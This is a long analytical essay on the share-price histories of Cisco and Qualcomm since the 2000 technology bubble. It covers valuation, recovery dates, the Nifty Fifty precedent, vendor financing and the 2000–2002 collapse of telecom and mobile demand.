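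Fiscal 2025 is an equally awkward end point for measuring growth because a $5.7 billion non-cash tax charge, which Qualcomm (2025) put at $5.29 a share, reduced the company's reported profit. A year later a tax benefit of the same size lifted reported profit to $13.6 billion, according to 金融界's *高通2026财年GAAP营收431.2亿美元同比降3%，第四财季GAAP净利润12.51亿美元扭亏* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without the charge, fiscal 2025 profit would have been about $11.2 billion, and growth since 2000 would have been 11.9% a year. Profit per share, also excluding the charge and adjusted for a two-for-one split in 2004, rose from $0.425 to $10.30, or 13.6% a year.

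Few large companies manage that. Qualcomm's sales also grew about 11% a year over those 25 years, from $3.2 billion to $44.3 billion in fiscal 2025, while Cisco's grew 4.5% a year.

### Where the growth went

Any change in a share price splits into a change in profit per share and a change in the P/E.

| | Period | Profit per share, yearly change | P/E at start and end | P/E, yearly change | Price, yearly change |
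|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 27 March 2000 to 10 December 2025 | +8.1% | 232 to 31 | −7.5% | 0.0% |
| Cisco | 27 March 2000 to mid-2026 | +9.0% | 232 to 33 | −7.1% | +1.3% |
| Qualcomm | 30 December 1999 to September 2025 | +14.5% | 565 to 33 | −10.5% | +2.5% |

The first Cisco row uses fiscal 2025 profit. The second uses fiscal 2026 profit and $111.53, the average price Cisco paid for its own shares in the quarter ending July 2026. Qualcomm's row uses a price of roughly $165, worked out from Ticker League's P/E. All the figures are based on reported earnings.

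Over nearly 26 years, Cisco's rising profit almost exactly offset the fall in its P/E, most of which came early. By July 2013, profit per share was more than five times its level at the peak, but the shares, even with dividends, were worth about a third of their peak value. That puts the P/E at about 14, below the market's long-run average. The ratio then more than doubled by 2025, which helped shareholders while total profit was flat.

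One-time charges lowered Qualcomm's reported profit at the start and the tax charge lowered it at the end, which inflated both P/E ratios. The conclusion is much the same on adjusted earnings, with profit per share growing 15% a year while the P/E fell 11% a year, from 285 to about 14. Adjusted earnings overstate the growth a little because they now leave out the cost of paying employees in shares, which was about $3.8 billion at Cisco in fiscal 2026.

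Including dividends, Cisco's shareholders earned about 1.5% a year from the peak to December 2025, nearly all of it from the dividends. Qualcomm's earned about 4.3% a year from the end of 1999 to 25 November 2026, calculated by compounding the yearly returns in Total Real Returns.

### When the shares got back to their old peaks

Cisco closed at $80.25 on 10 December 2025, passing its closing high of 27 March 2000 (Gulzar, 2025, *Cisco Systems, Inc. (CSCO) Shares Hit a record high*). People usually give that as the date Cisco recovered, but the date depends on how recovery is defined.

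| Measure | Cisco (peak 27 March 2000) | Qualcomm (peak 3 January 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Share price alone | 10 December 2025 | 2019 or 2020 |
| With dividends reinvested | December 2021 | 2019 |
| With dividends, after inflation | First half of 2026 | 2020 |

With dividends reinvested, Cisco's shares first ended a month worth more than at the peak in December 2021, according to the monthly series published by Inflation Tool, a website that restates prices in today's money. They fell back in 2022 and rose above the old peak again only in late 2024.

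After inflation, investors who bought at the peak waited longer to recover their money. On 12 December 2025, two days after the record close, they were still 21.8% behind in purchasing power with dividends included, according to Total Real Returns. They caught up in the next few months, as Cisco's shares reached $119.36 on 14 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), well above the price needed even after allowing for inflation since December. Without dividends, they were still about a fifth behind at that May record, because $80.06 in March 2000 was worth about $152 in December 2025 money, according to Inflation Tool.

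Qualcomm's dates are less exact because they come from yearly returns. With dividends, its shares ended 2018 about 12% below their end-1999 value and ended 2019 about 42% above it. They may also have recovered briefly in 2014, since they finished that year less than half a percent short. After inflation, they first ended a year above the old level in 2020, according to yearly figures from Total Real Returns. The price alone recovered between the end of 2018 and September 2020, when Ticker League puts Qualcomm's market value at $133 billion. That was more than at the peak, and there were fewer shares after adjusting for the 2004 split, so each share was worth more.

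Cisco's share price took six years longer than Qualcomm's to return to its bubble peak, although Qualcomm had the higher P/E. Qualcomm's profit grew much faster, which helped offset its higher starting ratio.

### The price that would have been right

A dollar put into Cisco at the peak had grown to about $2.10 by mid-2026, including dividends. At 10% a year, it would have grown to about $12. A buyer would therefore have earned 10% a year by paying a bit over a sixth of the peak price, or about $14 a share. The table repeats this calculation for Qualcomm, with its returns to November 2026, and for a return of 7%.

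| | Price paid | Adjusted P/E paid | Price for a 10% return | P/E at that price | Price for a 7% return | P/E at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $80.06 | 187 | $14 | 33 | $29 | 68 |
| Qualcomm | $175 | 285 | $42 | 69 | $89 | 145 |

Cisco's buyers paid almost six times the price that would have returned 10% a year, and Qualcomm's paid about four times. But even the prices that would have returned 10% were high relative to earnings. At the end of 1999, a P/E of 69 for Qualcomm would have looked reckless beside the market's long-run average of 15, yet it would have returned 10% a year for nearly 27 years. Investors who bought new shares from Qualcomm in July 1999, at a split-adjusted $39.13, did earn about that.

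These prices depend on the end date. If Cisco's owner had sold at $80.25 in December 2025, the right price would have been about $10 instead of $14. For Qualcomm, ending at its high on 29 May 2026 would raise the right price from $42 to $65, because its shares fell by about a third between then and late November. The required return matters even more. An investor who required 7% a year could have paid twice as much as one who required 10%.

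CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises a study of shares across the American market since 1956. The study compared prices with "clairvoyant value", what a share would have been worth to somebody who knew its future. Investors were good at picking out the companies that would grow fast, but the extra they paid for them was about twice what the later growth justified. The gap between the ratios of growth shares and cheap shares was widest at the end of 1999. Cisco and Qualcomm fit the pattern, since investors were right that both would grow faster than other companies.

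### The Nifty Fifty

The best evidence that high ratios can be worth paying comes from the boom of the early 1970s, when American fund managers favoured about fifty large growth companies, among them Coca-Cola, Merck, IBM, Xerox and Polaroid. People called them "one-decision" shares because an investor only had to decide to buy, never to sell. Siegel went back to them in an article of October 1998, less than two years before he warned about Cisco.

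The Nifty Fifty's average P/E in December 1972 was 41.9, against 18.9 for the S&P 500, according to The Investments Blog's *Nifty Fifty* (2012), which quotes Siegel's article. The shares lost most of their value in the 1973–74 bear market, and for years afterwards they served as a warning against paying too much for growth. But Siegel found that, from their peak, the fifty as a group matched the S&P 500 over the next 25 years, as InternetNews' *Lessons Of History* recounts, so on average the shares had been worth the premium. Real Investment Advice, which reprints parts of Siegel's article, concludes that the growth implied by the 1972 prices was about right.

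Leaving dividends aside, a share with a higher P/E earns the same return as one with a lower P/E if its profits grow faster by just enough to offset its P/E falling to the other's level. To match the market's return, the Nifty Fifty's profits had to grow about 3.2% a year faster than the market's for 25 years.

| | P/E compared with the S&P 500's | Extra profit growth needed per year, for 25 years |
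|---|---|---|
| Nifty Fifty average, December 1972 | 2.2 times | 3.2% |
| A Nifty Fifty share at 57 times earnings | 3.0 times | 4.5% |
| Polaroid, at 90 times earnings | 4.8 times | 6.4% |
| Cisco, March 2000 (adjusted) | 6.5 times | 7.8% |
| Qualcomm, December 1999 (adjusted) | 10.0 times | 9.6% |

Returns differed between the cheaper and more expensive shares in the group. Siegel divided the fifty in half by P/E, and the cheaper 25 returned 14% a year between 1972 and 1998, against 12.7% for the S&P 500, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. Buyers could have paid about a third more for those 25 in 1972 and still matched the index. Among the expensive half, no share that started above 57 times earnings kept up with the market. In the table's terms, some of America's fifty best-regarded companies could outgrow the market by 3% a year for a generation, but none could make up for a ratio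 that required 4.5%.

The American investor Howard Marks says that about half of the group, the companies whose growth lasted, gave respectable returns over 25 years even to people who bought at the top. He concludes that very high valuations can be justified for a "rare breed of company", as quoted by eInvesting for Beginners. Such companies are hard to identify in advance, and people who bought Polaroid in 1972 mistakenly thought they had found one.

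Consumer and drug companies such as Philip Morris, Procter & Gamble and Pfizer tended to beat the market, while every technology company in the group, including IBM, Xerox and Kodak, trailed it. InternetNews offers two explanations, which are hard to separate. Technology companies may find it harder to stay on top because they have to keep new products compatible with old ones, while newcomers do not. The technology shares were also the expensive ones, so they would probably have lagged even if their businesses had held up as well as Coca-Cola's.

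The group of 2000 did worse. Schwartz and Attia followed the 20 largest technology companies of March 2000, plus Amazon, and found that only Microsoft and Amazon beat the market over the next 20 years. Amazon was not one of the 20 largest and was included partly with hindsight. Without it, only one company in 20 beat the market. On average, the sales of the companies that lagged grew more than twice as fast as those of the S&P 500 over both ten and twenty years, but their shares had been too expensive in 2000.

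Part of the contrast between 1972 and 2000 is that prices differed more than the companies did. Hirschey (2001), in *Cisco and the Kids (corrected)*, put the average P/E of the Nifty Fifty at 37.3, a little lower than Siegel did. In 2000 the average ratio of the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq, was six to eight times the highest the Nifty Fifty reached. An average of ratios exaggerates the gap, as it did for Siegel's technology giants, but Cisco's ratio alone was more than four times the Nifty Fifty's average.

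The end date of Siegel's measurement also helps the Nifty Fifty. He started at the worst possible date, the peak of December 1972, which makes the result more impressive. But he ended in 1998, when investors were again paying a great deal for large growth companies and the gap between expensive and cheap shares was nearing the record it set at the end of 1999. If the price of the fifty had been a quarter lower at the end, their return would have been about 1.3 percentage points a year lower over the whole 25 years, the same margin by which the cheaper half beat the index. An investor who bought at the same peak and had to sell in 1977, when that gap was narrowest, would have had no reason to think the 1972 prices were fair.

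## Why did Cisco's sales and shares collapse?

Cisco's sales grew 55% year on year in the quarter to January 2001, then fell 4% year on year in the next quarter. Phone and internet companies had been buying its equipment with borrowed money, some of it lent by Cisco itself, and they stopped ordering when investors stopped funding them. By then Cisco had bought or promised to buy more than $2 billion of parts that it could not use. Its shares had already lost more than half their value before its profit showed any sign of trouble.

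### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

American phone companies and start-ups spent the late 1990s building networks for a surge in internet traffic. People in the industry commonly said that traffic doubled every three months or every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, wrote that it was doubling every 90 days in 1999. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year. *Internet growth*, by Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, found that traffic was in fact about doubling each year.

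The main American long-distance links carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and an estimated 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000, so traffic roughly doubled each year. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes, more than a thousand times the actual figure.

The claim had once been roughly true, as internet traffic grew a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, doubling every three or four months. In *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the later version to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. The department attributed the figure to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the phone company WorldCom, but cited a paper by another company, Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

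According to Odlyzko, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's network, not the traffic on it. In *off-topic*, a reply on the same list, Jessica Yu (2010) remembered the figure as describing UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to accuse anyone of deliberately misleading the public. On either account, the figure did not describe the internet as a whole. If Odlyzko is right, the mistake was also circular, because other carriers would have been treating UUNET's new capacity as evidence of demand for their own.

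Hardly anyone could check. The internet-measurement group CAIDA noted in 2001 that there had been no real traffic data since the American government's own network closed in 1995.

It is hard to say how much of the building boom the claim caused. A carrier that planned three years ahead at the 100-day rate would have built about 250 times too much. Nobody built on that scale, so carriers can't have taken the figure literally. But the claim made almost any plan look modest, and it helped start-ups with little revenue raise money.

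### Loans from the suppliers

One such start-up was Winstar, which sold broadband over fixed radio links. It had paid for its network with high-risk bonds and seven rounds of preferred stock, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001). Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, extended it $2 billion of credit to buy equipment, and Cisco extended $500 million. Cecelia Ricci, a finance professor at Montclair State University, said she needed about three hours with Winstar's accounts to conclude that it could not survive.

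This is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers, or guarantees their debts, so that they can buy its products. Suppose Alder Pumps lends an oil driller $10 million to buy pumps that cost $6 million to make. Alder reports an immediate $4 million profit, although it has received no cash. If the driller goes bankrupt before repaying anything, Alder must write off the full $10 million. It also loses a customer, probably when its other customers are in trouble too.

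Cisco's accounts were more cautious than Alder's, because Cisco subtracted reserves for leases and loans from its reported sales, but its loans could be riskier. Some covered network installation and the customer's day-to-day expenses as well as the equipment, so a customer could owe Cisco more than it had spent on Cisco's products.

Suppliers lent to companies like Winstar because carriers often would not consider a bid without financing, and a supplier that refused to lend expected a rival to take the order. Kevin Buehler of the consultancy McKinsey told Euromoney's *Vendor finance* that lending was "rational to some extent" for firms in that position. Bill Lesieur, an industry analyst, told eWeek that the suppliers had cared more about landing contracts, to show growth, than about checking borrowers. The suppliers' share prices assumed years of very fast growth, which gave them a reason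 to put contracts first.

Among the big North American suppliers, Lucent lent the most and Cisco the least:

| | Credit promised to customers | Share of a year's sales | Of which lent or guaranteed so far | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2000 | $8.1 billion | 24% | $2.1 billion | 6% |
| Nortel, December 2000 | $4.1 billion | 13% | – | – |
| Cisco | $1.9 billion (July 2001) | 9% | $0.5 billion (December 2000) | 2% |

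Lucent's figures come from its annual filing, as quoted in *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001), and include $1.4 billion of guarantees. The guarantees had more than tripled in a year, while the loans had shrunk slightly. Nortel, a Canadian company, had sales of 45.9 billion Canadian dollars (roughly 31 billion American dollars) in 2000, according to Research Money's *Nortel Networks R&D breaks Cdn$6 billion* (2001). Cisco's loans outstanding are from eWeek, and its commitments are from its annual report. The commitments appear to be loans not yet made, so they can be added to the loans outstanding, which gives a total of about 10% of sales.

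Ricci gave a much higher figure, saying that 30% of Cisco's revenue came through customer financing. That would be $6.7 billion of the $22.3 billion Cisco sold in fiscal 2001. Cisco's loans, promised loans and equipment leases came to about $3.9 billion, or 18% of revenue, and customers never drew some of that. The 30% looks too high unless Ricci was also counting ordinary trade credit.

Vendor financing was therefore a serious risk for Lucent but can explain only a small part of Cisco's growth. Cisco's customers had mostly raised their money from bond and share investors, and Cisco depended on those investors continuing to fund them.

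### Shortages and double orders

Parts for network equipment were scarce in 2000, and customers had to wait for some products. A customer could place the same order with several distributors, take the first delivery and cancel the rest. Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001), covering the quarter to January, lists the risk that, if delivery times stay long, customers may place the same orders through several of its sales channels or cancel them.

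Suppose customers wanted 100 routers last year and want 140 this year. If they order 28 of this year's routers twice, orders come to 168, and growth looks like 68% instead of 40%. Once delivery times shorten, they stop placing duplicate orders. If they want 140 routers again next year, orders fall by 17% although real demand hasn't changed.

Cisco was doing something similar to its own suppliers. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said demand had exceeded expectations through most of 2000. To secure scarce parts, the company stocked up, signed long-term purchase commitments and lent money to parts makers, all of which relied on its customers' orders being real. Between July 2000 and January 2001, its raw materials rose from $145 million to $941 million, its total inventory doubled to $2.5 billion, and its financing for suppliers rose from $25 million to $645 million.

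Nobody published an estimate of how many orders were duplicates. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, said that orders went from more than 70% above the previous year's level in November 2000 to 30% below it a few months later. If the previous year's orders had grown roughly in line with sales, then orders more than halved over those months. Double ordering could explain the whole drop only if more than half of November's orders were duplicates. That is hard to believe, so real demand must have fallen as well.

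### The orders vanish

The start-ups needed new money every year, because their networks cost far more to build than they earned. Raising it became much harder in 2000, according to the SEC's later complaint about Nortel's accounts. By September Nortel's revenue was falling hundreds of millions of dollars short of its internal projections. By mid-October the company expected to miss its target for the year by almost $2 billion.

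NETtel, to which Nortel had extended $150 million of credit, filed for bankruptcy that October. The highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, so Nortel could have recovered at most 14 cents on the dollar if NETtel had drawn all the credit. ICG Communications, which had $180 million from Cisco, also went bankrupt. Convergent Communications, which had borrowed $103 million from Cisco to buy equipment, and Winstar, which owed Lucent $700 million, went bankrupt in April 2001, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by breaking its promise to lend. Teligent, a competitor of Winstar, also faced threats of bankruptcy at the end of 2000, even though it had no vendor financing.

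Lucent's sales in the last quarter of 2000 were 26% lower than a year earlier, according to InternetNews' *10000 Jobs Cut at Lucent*. Its finance chief, Deborah Hopkins, listed more selective lending among the causes, so some of the earlier sales had probably depended on easy credit. Lucent later set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over two years. Nortel reported a loss of $2.58 billion for the first quarter of 2001 and blamed tighter capital markets and the slowing economy, according to Tech Monitor.

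Cisco's sales held up for longer and then fell faster.

| Quarter ending | Sales ($ million) | Reported profit ($ million) | Adjusted profit ($ million) | Highest share price | Lowest share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | 4,357 | 816 | 897 | $57.63 | $35.00 |
| April 2000 | 4,933 | 641 | 1,005 | $80.06 | $54.75 |
| July 2000 | 5,720 | 796 | 1,198 | $71.44 | $50.55 |
| October 2000 | 6,519 | 798 | 1,363 | $68.62 | $49.81 |
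| January 2001 | 6,748 | 874 | 1,330 | $56.75 | $33.31 |
| April 2001 | 4,728 | −2,693 | 230 | $38.25 | $13.62 |
| July 2001 | 4,298 | 7 | 163 | $23.48 | $16.20 |

The figures are from Cisco's 2001 annual report, and those for January 2000 are slightly lower than first published. Sales fell 30% in a single quarter. In Cisco's May results, Chambers said this might be "the fastest deceleration any company of our size has ever experienced".

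Most of the loss in the April quarter came from a $2.25 billion charge for inventory that Cisco did not expect to use, including parts it had only promised to buy. The charge equaled nearly half the quarter's sales and cut the gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the products, from 62% to 7%. By the end of July Cisco had used $572 million of the reserve created by the charge, including $329 million to get out of purchase contracts and only $105 million for parts it scrapped. It might still have been committed to buying another $850 million of inventory.

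Cisco also cut about 6,000 regular jobs and took a further $1.17 billion of charges for severance, empty offices and failed acquisitions. It lost $1.01 billion in the year to July 2001, its first annual loss in 11 years as a public company, according to Fox News' *Cisco Net Profit Tumbles 99 Percent*. Sales for the whole year still rose 18% because the first half was strong.

Cisco's adjusted results showed a profit of $3.09 billion instead of a loss, because they left out the inventory charge and the restructuring and acquisition costs (Cisco, 2001). Losses on closed offices may be one-time costs, but ordering parts is an ordinary part of making equipment, and Cisco had ordered too many in order to win sales that it counted in full. The reported loss is therefore the better measure of its performance.

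The collapse also cut Cisco's unrealised gains on its holdings in listed companies by $5.76 billion during the year, more than twice the inventory charge. Accounting rules let Cisco record that loss directly on the balance sheet, so it did not reduce reported profit.

Lending cost Cisco much less than parts did. Its provision for doubtful accounts rose from $40 million to $268 million in the year. The reserves and unearned income that it deducted from its lease receivables rose from 15% of the total to 58%.

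### How much of the fall came from telecom companies?

Cisco depended less on carriers than Lucent and Nortel did. It got about 65% to 70% of its 2000 revenue from ordinary businesses, and that share later rose to about 80%, according to the journalist Jim Christie. Quarterly sales fell from $6.75 billion in January 2001 to $4.8 billion, a figure Cisco published, in the spring of 2002. If the 80% share applies to that spring, sales to carriers fell by more than half, while sales to other businesses fell by 12% to 19%.

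On those figures, carriers caused between 55% and 70% of the drop, although they had been only about a third of Cisco's business. The rest came from companies that had no part in the telecom boom and were cutting back as the recession began. Chambers blamed the economy and capital spending and said little about Cisco's own decisions. His account explains why orders fell, but not why Cisco was holding so many parts at the time.

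### Did the shares fall because profits fell?

Cisco's shares peaked in March 2000, but its adjusted profit kept growing until October. The shares had fallen 58% by their winter low of $33.31, even though every set of results published since the peak had shown higher adjusted profit than the quarter before. They fell to $13.62 before Cisco published its April 2001 results, the first to show a collapse in profit. At their low in October 2002, they had lost nearly 90% of their peak value, which puts the price under $9. About two-thirds of the total dollar fall in the share price therefore came before Cisco reported any drop in adjusted profit, and more than nine-tenths came before it reported the collapse.

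This seems to show that the fall came almost entirely from a lower price-to-earnings ratio. But investors try to look ahead and may have seen the collapse coming by the winter. The next table compares the trailing P/E at three dates with the price divided by Cisco's earnings over the following four quarters, which nobody could have known at the time. Both ratios use adjusted earnings.

| | Price | Profit per share, last four quarters | Trailing P/E | Profit per share, next four quarters | P/E on next four quarters |
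|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, March 2000 | $80.06 | $0.43 | 187 | $0.65 | 123 |
| Low of the quarter to January 2001 | $33.31 | $0.59 | 56 | $0.27 | 123 |
| Low of the quarter to April 2001 | $13.62 | $0.65 | 21 | $0.18 | 76 |

Between the peak and the winter low, Cisco's price-to-earnings ratio based on past earnings fell 70%, while earnings per share rose. The ratio based on the following year's earnings did not change, because those earnings fell as much as the price. By the spring low, the following year's earnings were 72% lower than at the peak, and the ratio based on them was about 40% lower.

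Cisco's shares fell mainly because investors would no longer pay so high a multiple of its earnings. Cisco reported a loss of $268 million in the quarter to October 2001, then profits of $660 million in the quarter to January 2002 and $729 million in the next. The $729 million came to $0.10 a share, a yearly rate of $0.40, which was more than the roughly $0.34 Cisco had earned in the year before the peak on the same reported measure. If investors had marked the shares down only because of a bad year, the price should have recovered with the profit, but it fell to more than a third below its spring 2001 low.

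So over the whole fall, from March 2000 to October 2002, none of the loss came from lower earnings. The P/E on reported earnings fell from 232 to about 22. To earn 10% a year over ten years, buyers at the bottom needed profit per share to grow by about 11% a year, compared with 41% for buyers at the peak.

Cisco's shareholders gave up on rapid growth before its management did. In August 2001, with quarterly profit down 99%, Chambers still described long-term growth of 30% to 50% a year as "a stretch, but an achievable goal", according to CNNMoney's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001). Cisco's profit grew by about 12% a year from the spring of 2002 until 2013, roughly the rate that its share price had implied at the bottom.

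## Why did Qualcomm's shares fall while mobile use kept growing?

Qualcomm's shares closed at a high of $179.31 on 3 January 2000. According to Total Real Returns, they had lost 86.75% by 5 August 2002, which implies a price of about $23.76. Cisco's shares fell by almost the same percentage, but its sales had collapsed, while Qualcomm's main business kept growing. The number of mobile subscribers worldwide rose from about 304 million in 1998 to 558 million in 2000, according to estimates from the research firm IDC that Qualcomm quoted.

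### Chips and royalties

After Qualcomm sold its network division and its phone factories, it earned nearly all its profit from chips and patent licenses. It designed chips for CDMA phones, paid outside factories to make them, and sold them to phone makers. A phone maker that licensed its patents paid an up-front fee of several million dollars (Qualcomm, 2000) and then a royalty, usually a percentage of each phone's selling price.

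Qualcomm sold its phone business to Kyocera for $242 million. Kyocera agreed to buy most of its CDMA chips from Qualcomm for five years while it continued to pay royalties, so Qualcomm earned income from Kyocera through both chips and licences.

Qualcomm sold 65 million phone chips in fiscal 2002, which ended that September. Its chip division took in about $24 for each phone that used its chips and made about $7 of that before tax. If Qualcomm supplied 90% of the chips in CDMA phones, as analysts estimated in 2000, manufacturers made about 72 million such phones, and royalties came to about $10 a phone. Roughly $9 of that was profit, because the licensing division's operating margin was 89%. A phone with a competitor's chip therefore still brought Qualcomm more than half the profit of a phone with its own.

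This business needed little capital. In fiscal 2002, Qualcomm reported capital spending of $142 million, or 5% of sales, and $968 million in cash from operations. If phone makers sold twice as many phones, Qualcomm's royalties would double without Qualcomm having to build a new factory.

Third-generation networks, which would carry data much faster, made the prospect even more attractive. Most of the world's carriers used GSM, a rival technology that earned Qualcomm no CDMA royalties, and only about one in eight mobile subscribers worldwide used CDMA in 2000. But all versions of the new standard used CDMA. Carriers with CDMA networks could upgrade to CDMA2000, and GSM carriers planned to adopt WCDMA. Qualcomm had already extended many of its licences to both, at the same royalty rate, so investors could imagine a royalty on almost every phone in the world.

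Qualcomm's royalties depend on phone sales, not on the number of people using phones. If 30 million people join CDMA networks every year, the number of subscribers keeps rising, but sales to new subscribers stay flat. Falling phone prices also reduce the royalty on each phone. In November 2000 Qualcomm expected the average price of a CDMA phone to drop by 20%, according to CNNfn's *Qualcomm beats Street* (2000).

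### Most of the fall came in six months

Qualcomm's shares lost 53% in 2000, 39% in 2001 and 28% in 2002, a combined loss of 79%. This is less than the full fall from peak to trough because the shares rose by about half between August 2002 and the end of that year.

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2000 | Highest close | $179.31 |
| 1 February 2000 | Investors react to China Unicom's agreement to use CDMA | Up 7% |
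| 1 June 2000 | South Korea bans handset subsidies | – |
| 5 June 2000 | Qualcomm confirms that China Unicom has postponed CDMA | Down 7.5% to $67.25 |
| 14 June 2000 | Qualcomm's managers tell analysts that Korean business is slowing | Down nearly $11 to $70.50 |
| 15 June 2000 | Two analysts cut their forecasts | Down 12.8% to $61.44 |
| 7 July 2000 | Three Korean carriers say they will use WCDMA | Down 8% to $56.63 |
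| 16 January 2001 | Globalstar, a satellite phone company that Qualcomm part-owned, stops paying its debts | – |
| 5 August 2002 | Lowest close | About $23.76 |
| 19 September 2002 | Qualcomm forecasts record chip sales | – |

Nearly four-fifths of the total dollar fall came in the first six months. The four bad days in June and July 2000 together took about 36% off the price. Over the other days between 3 January and 7 July, the shares lost about half their value. Some of that loss probably reflected the same news, since worries about China dated from February. But on 7 March, three days before the Nasdaq's peak, Qualcomm was worth $91 billion, or roughly $130 a share, having already lost more than a quarter of its value while other technology shares were still rising.

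### South Korea

South Korea was Qualcomm's largest market. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Once Highflying Qualcomm Stock Declines Again on Latest Bad News*, analysts estimated that it provided 30% of revenue and half of earnings, and the subsidy ban effectively doubled the price of a phone there. Edward Snyder of the brokerage Chase H&Q thought the ban could cut worldwide sales of CDMA phones by 10% to 15%, according to CNNfn's *Qualcomm fall continues* (2000).

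Qualcomm (2000) warned on 28 June of "modestly lower" chip orders. In July it forecast a drop of 2 to 3 million chips, according to RCR Wireless News' *Qualcomm anticipates falling chip sales due to South Korea slowdown*. The actual drop was larger, from 15 million chips in the June quarter to 11 million in the September quarter. Comparable sales that quarter were 11% lower than a year earlier.

The damage from the ban did not last. Qualcomm expected to ship 14 million chips in the following quarter, and its sales to Korean customers rose from about $700 million in fiscal 2000 to $940 million in fiscal 2001 and $1.1 billion in fiscal 2002. Those customers included Samsung and LG, which also exported phones, so the figures are a better measure of Qualcomm's income than of demand inside Korea. But a ban that hurt Qualcomm for one quarter cannot justify an 87% fall in its shares.

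### China

Computerworld (2000) reported that in January 2000 China Unicom, the country's second-largest phone company, agreed to build a CDMA network with room for 10 million subscribers that year. A Unicom executive had earlier hoped for 40 million by the end of 2003. After Unicom postponed the plan, some analysts expected a delay of up to three years, and Snyder thought China would probably never use Qualcomm's version of CDMA.

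Snyder was wrong. Unicom launched a nationwide CDMA2000 network on 28 March 2003 (Qualcomm, 2003), although much later than investors had hoped. China had barely begun to contribute to Qualcomm's sales before then, so it could hardly have reduced them. Unicom's decision reduced only the growth that investors expected.

### The rival version and the late networks

The Korean carriers' choice of WCDMA raised a more serious doubt. Nokia and Motorola, two of the largest phone makers, had not yet licensed Qualcomm's WCDMA patents in July 2000, and some analysts thought Qualcomm's patent position was weaker in WCDMA. Qualcomm was also less certain to win the sales of WCDMA chips. If it could not collect royalties on WCDMA, investors had lost the best reason for paying so much for its shares.

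By November 2001, however, Qualcomm listed both companies among its third-generation licensees, and it said no licensee would pay a lower rate on third-generation products than on older ones. Its shares, then at $53.52, went on to lose more than half their value. Korean carriers had introduced Qualcomm's preferred version first, and by October 2002 that version had 15 million users, 46% of the country's mobile subscribers.

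WCDMA networks arrived late, and European carriers' debts are one of the usual explanations. In 2000, carriers paid about £22 billion for third-generation spectrum in Britain and about €50 billion in Germany, which left them less money to build networks. These debts could not have hurt Qualcomm's existing sales much, because customers in the United States, South Korea and Japan provided 88% of its revenue in fiscal 2000 and 92% in fiscal 2001. The shares had also lost more than half their value before the German auction ended in August 2000.

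The debts could only delay future royalties. According to Qualcomm, WCDMA provided only 12% of the royalties that licensees reported at the start of fiscal 2004, and 26% by the end of that year. If all of Qualcomm's future profits had arrived three years late, an investor who required a return of 10% a year should have paid 25% less for the shares. The shares fell 87%, so investors must also have come to expect much smaller profits, or have paid too much in the first place.

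### Losses on other companies

Qualcomm put money into carriers that would build CDMA networks, because it would earn royalties on the phones their customers bought. This was close to vendor financing, and Qualcomm did more of it than Cisco relative to sales. At the end of fiscal 2002, one Mexican carrier, Pegaso, owed Qualcomm $821 million, or 27% of Qualcomm's sales that year. Cisco's loans and promised loans had come to about 10% of its sales.

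Globalstar was the worst of these bets. Qualcomm helped found it in 1994 and sold it phones and ground stations, partly on credit. Revenue from Globalstar fell from $124 million in the last quarter of 1999 to $7 million a year later, according to Qualcomm, and Qualcomm took $636 million of charges in fiscal 2001. It also wrote down investments in Leap Wireless, an American carrier, and NetZero, an internet provider. Its Brazilian phone company, Vésper, lost money until Qualcomm gave it up. Pegaso turned out better because the Spanish group Telefónica bought control of it and Pegaso repaid $435 million in November 2002.

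The division that held these investments lost $1.13 billion before tax in fiscal 2001 and $507 million in fiscal 2002. Together, the losses came to about $2 per Qualcomm share, which directly explains less than 2% of the fall of more than $155 in the share price. They may also have made investors doubt that CDMA would spread through Latin America.

### Did the business shrink?

| Fiscal year | Total sales ($ million) | Reported profit ($ million) | Chip division sales ($ million) | Licensing division sales ($ million) | Phone chips shipped (million) |
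|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3,937 | 201 | – | 454 | – |
| 2000 | 3,197 | 622 | 1,239 | 705 | 52 |
| 2001 | 2,680 | −578 | 1,365 | 782 | 58 |
| 2002 | 2,915 | 360 | 1,591 | 847 | 65 |
| 2003 | 3,847 | 827 | about 2,420 | about 1,000 | – |
| 2004 | 4,880 | 1,720 | about 3,070 | about 1,320 | 137 |

These figures include later restatements. Qualcomm first reported a profit of $670 million for fiscal 2000, which did not yet include its share of Vésper's losses, and sales of $3.04 billion for fiscal 2002, which included Vésper's sales.

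Qualcomm's total sales fell by almost a third between fiscal 1999 and fiscal 2001, mostly because of businesses that it had sold or that had failed. Sales from the phone business fell from $419 million in fiscal 2000 to nothing in fiscal 2001, while sales from Globalstar fell by $310 million. Without those two, sales rose about 9% in fiscal 2001 and, leaving out Vésper as well, 11% in fiscal 2002. Royalties from outside licensees grew from $661 million in fiscal 2001 to $725 million in fiscal 2002, $838 million in fiscal 2003 and $1.14 billion in fiscal 2004.

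Profit from the core business stalled for a year. The chip division's pre-tax profit fell from $392 million to $306 million in fiscal 2001, as Qualcomm spent more on developing third-generation chips. Higher licensing profit made up for nearly all of this, so the two divisions together earned $1.03 billion in fiscal 2000, $1.01 billion in fiscal 2001 and $1.20 billion in fiscal 2002. Their profit grew by an average of 8% a year over that period, but people who bought shares at the end of 1999 needed profit to grow 43% a year for a decade to earn a 10% return.

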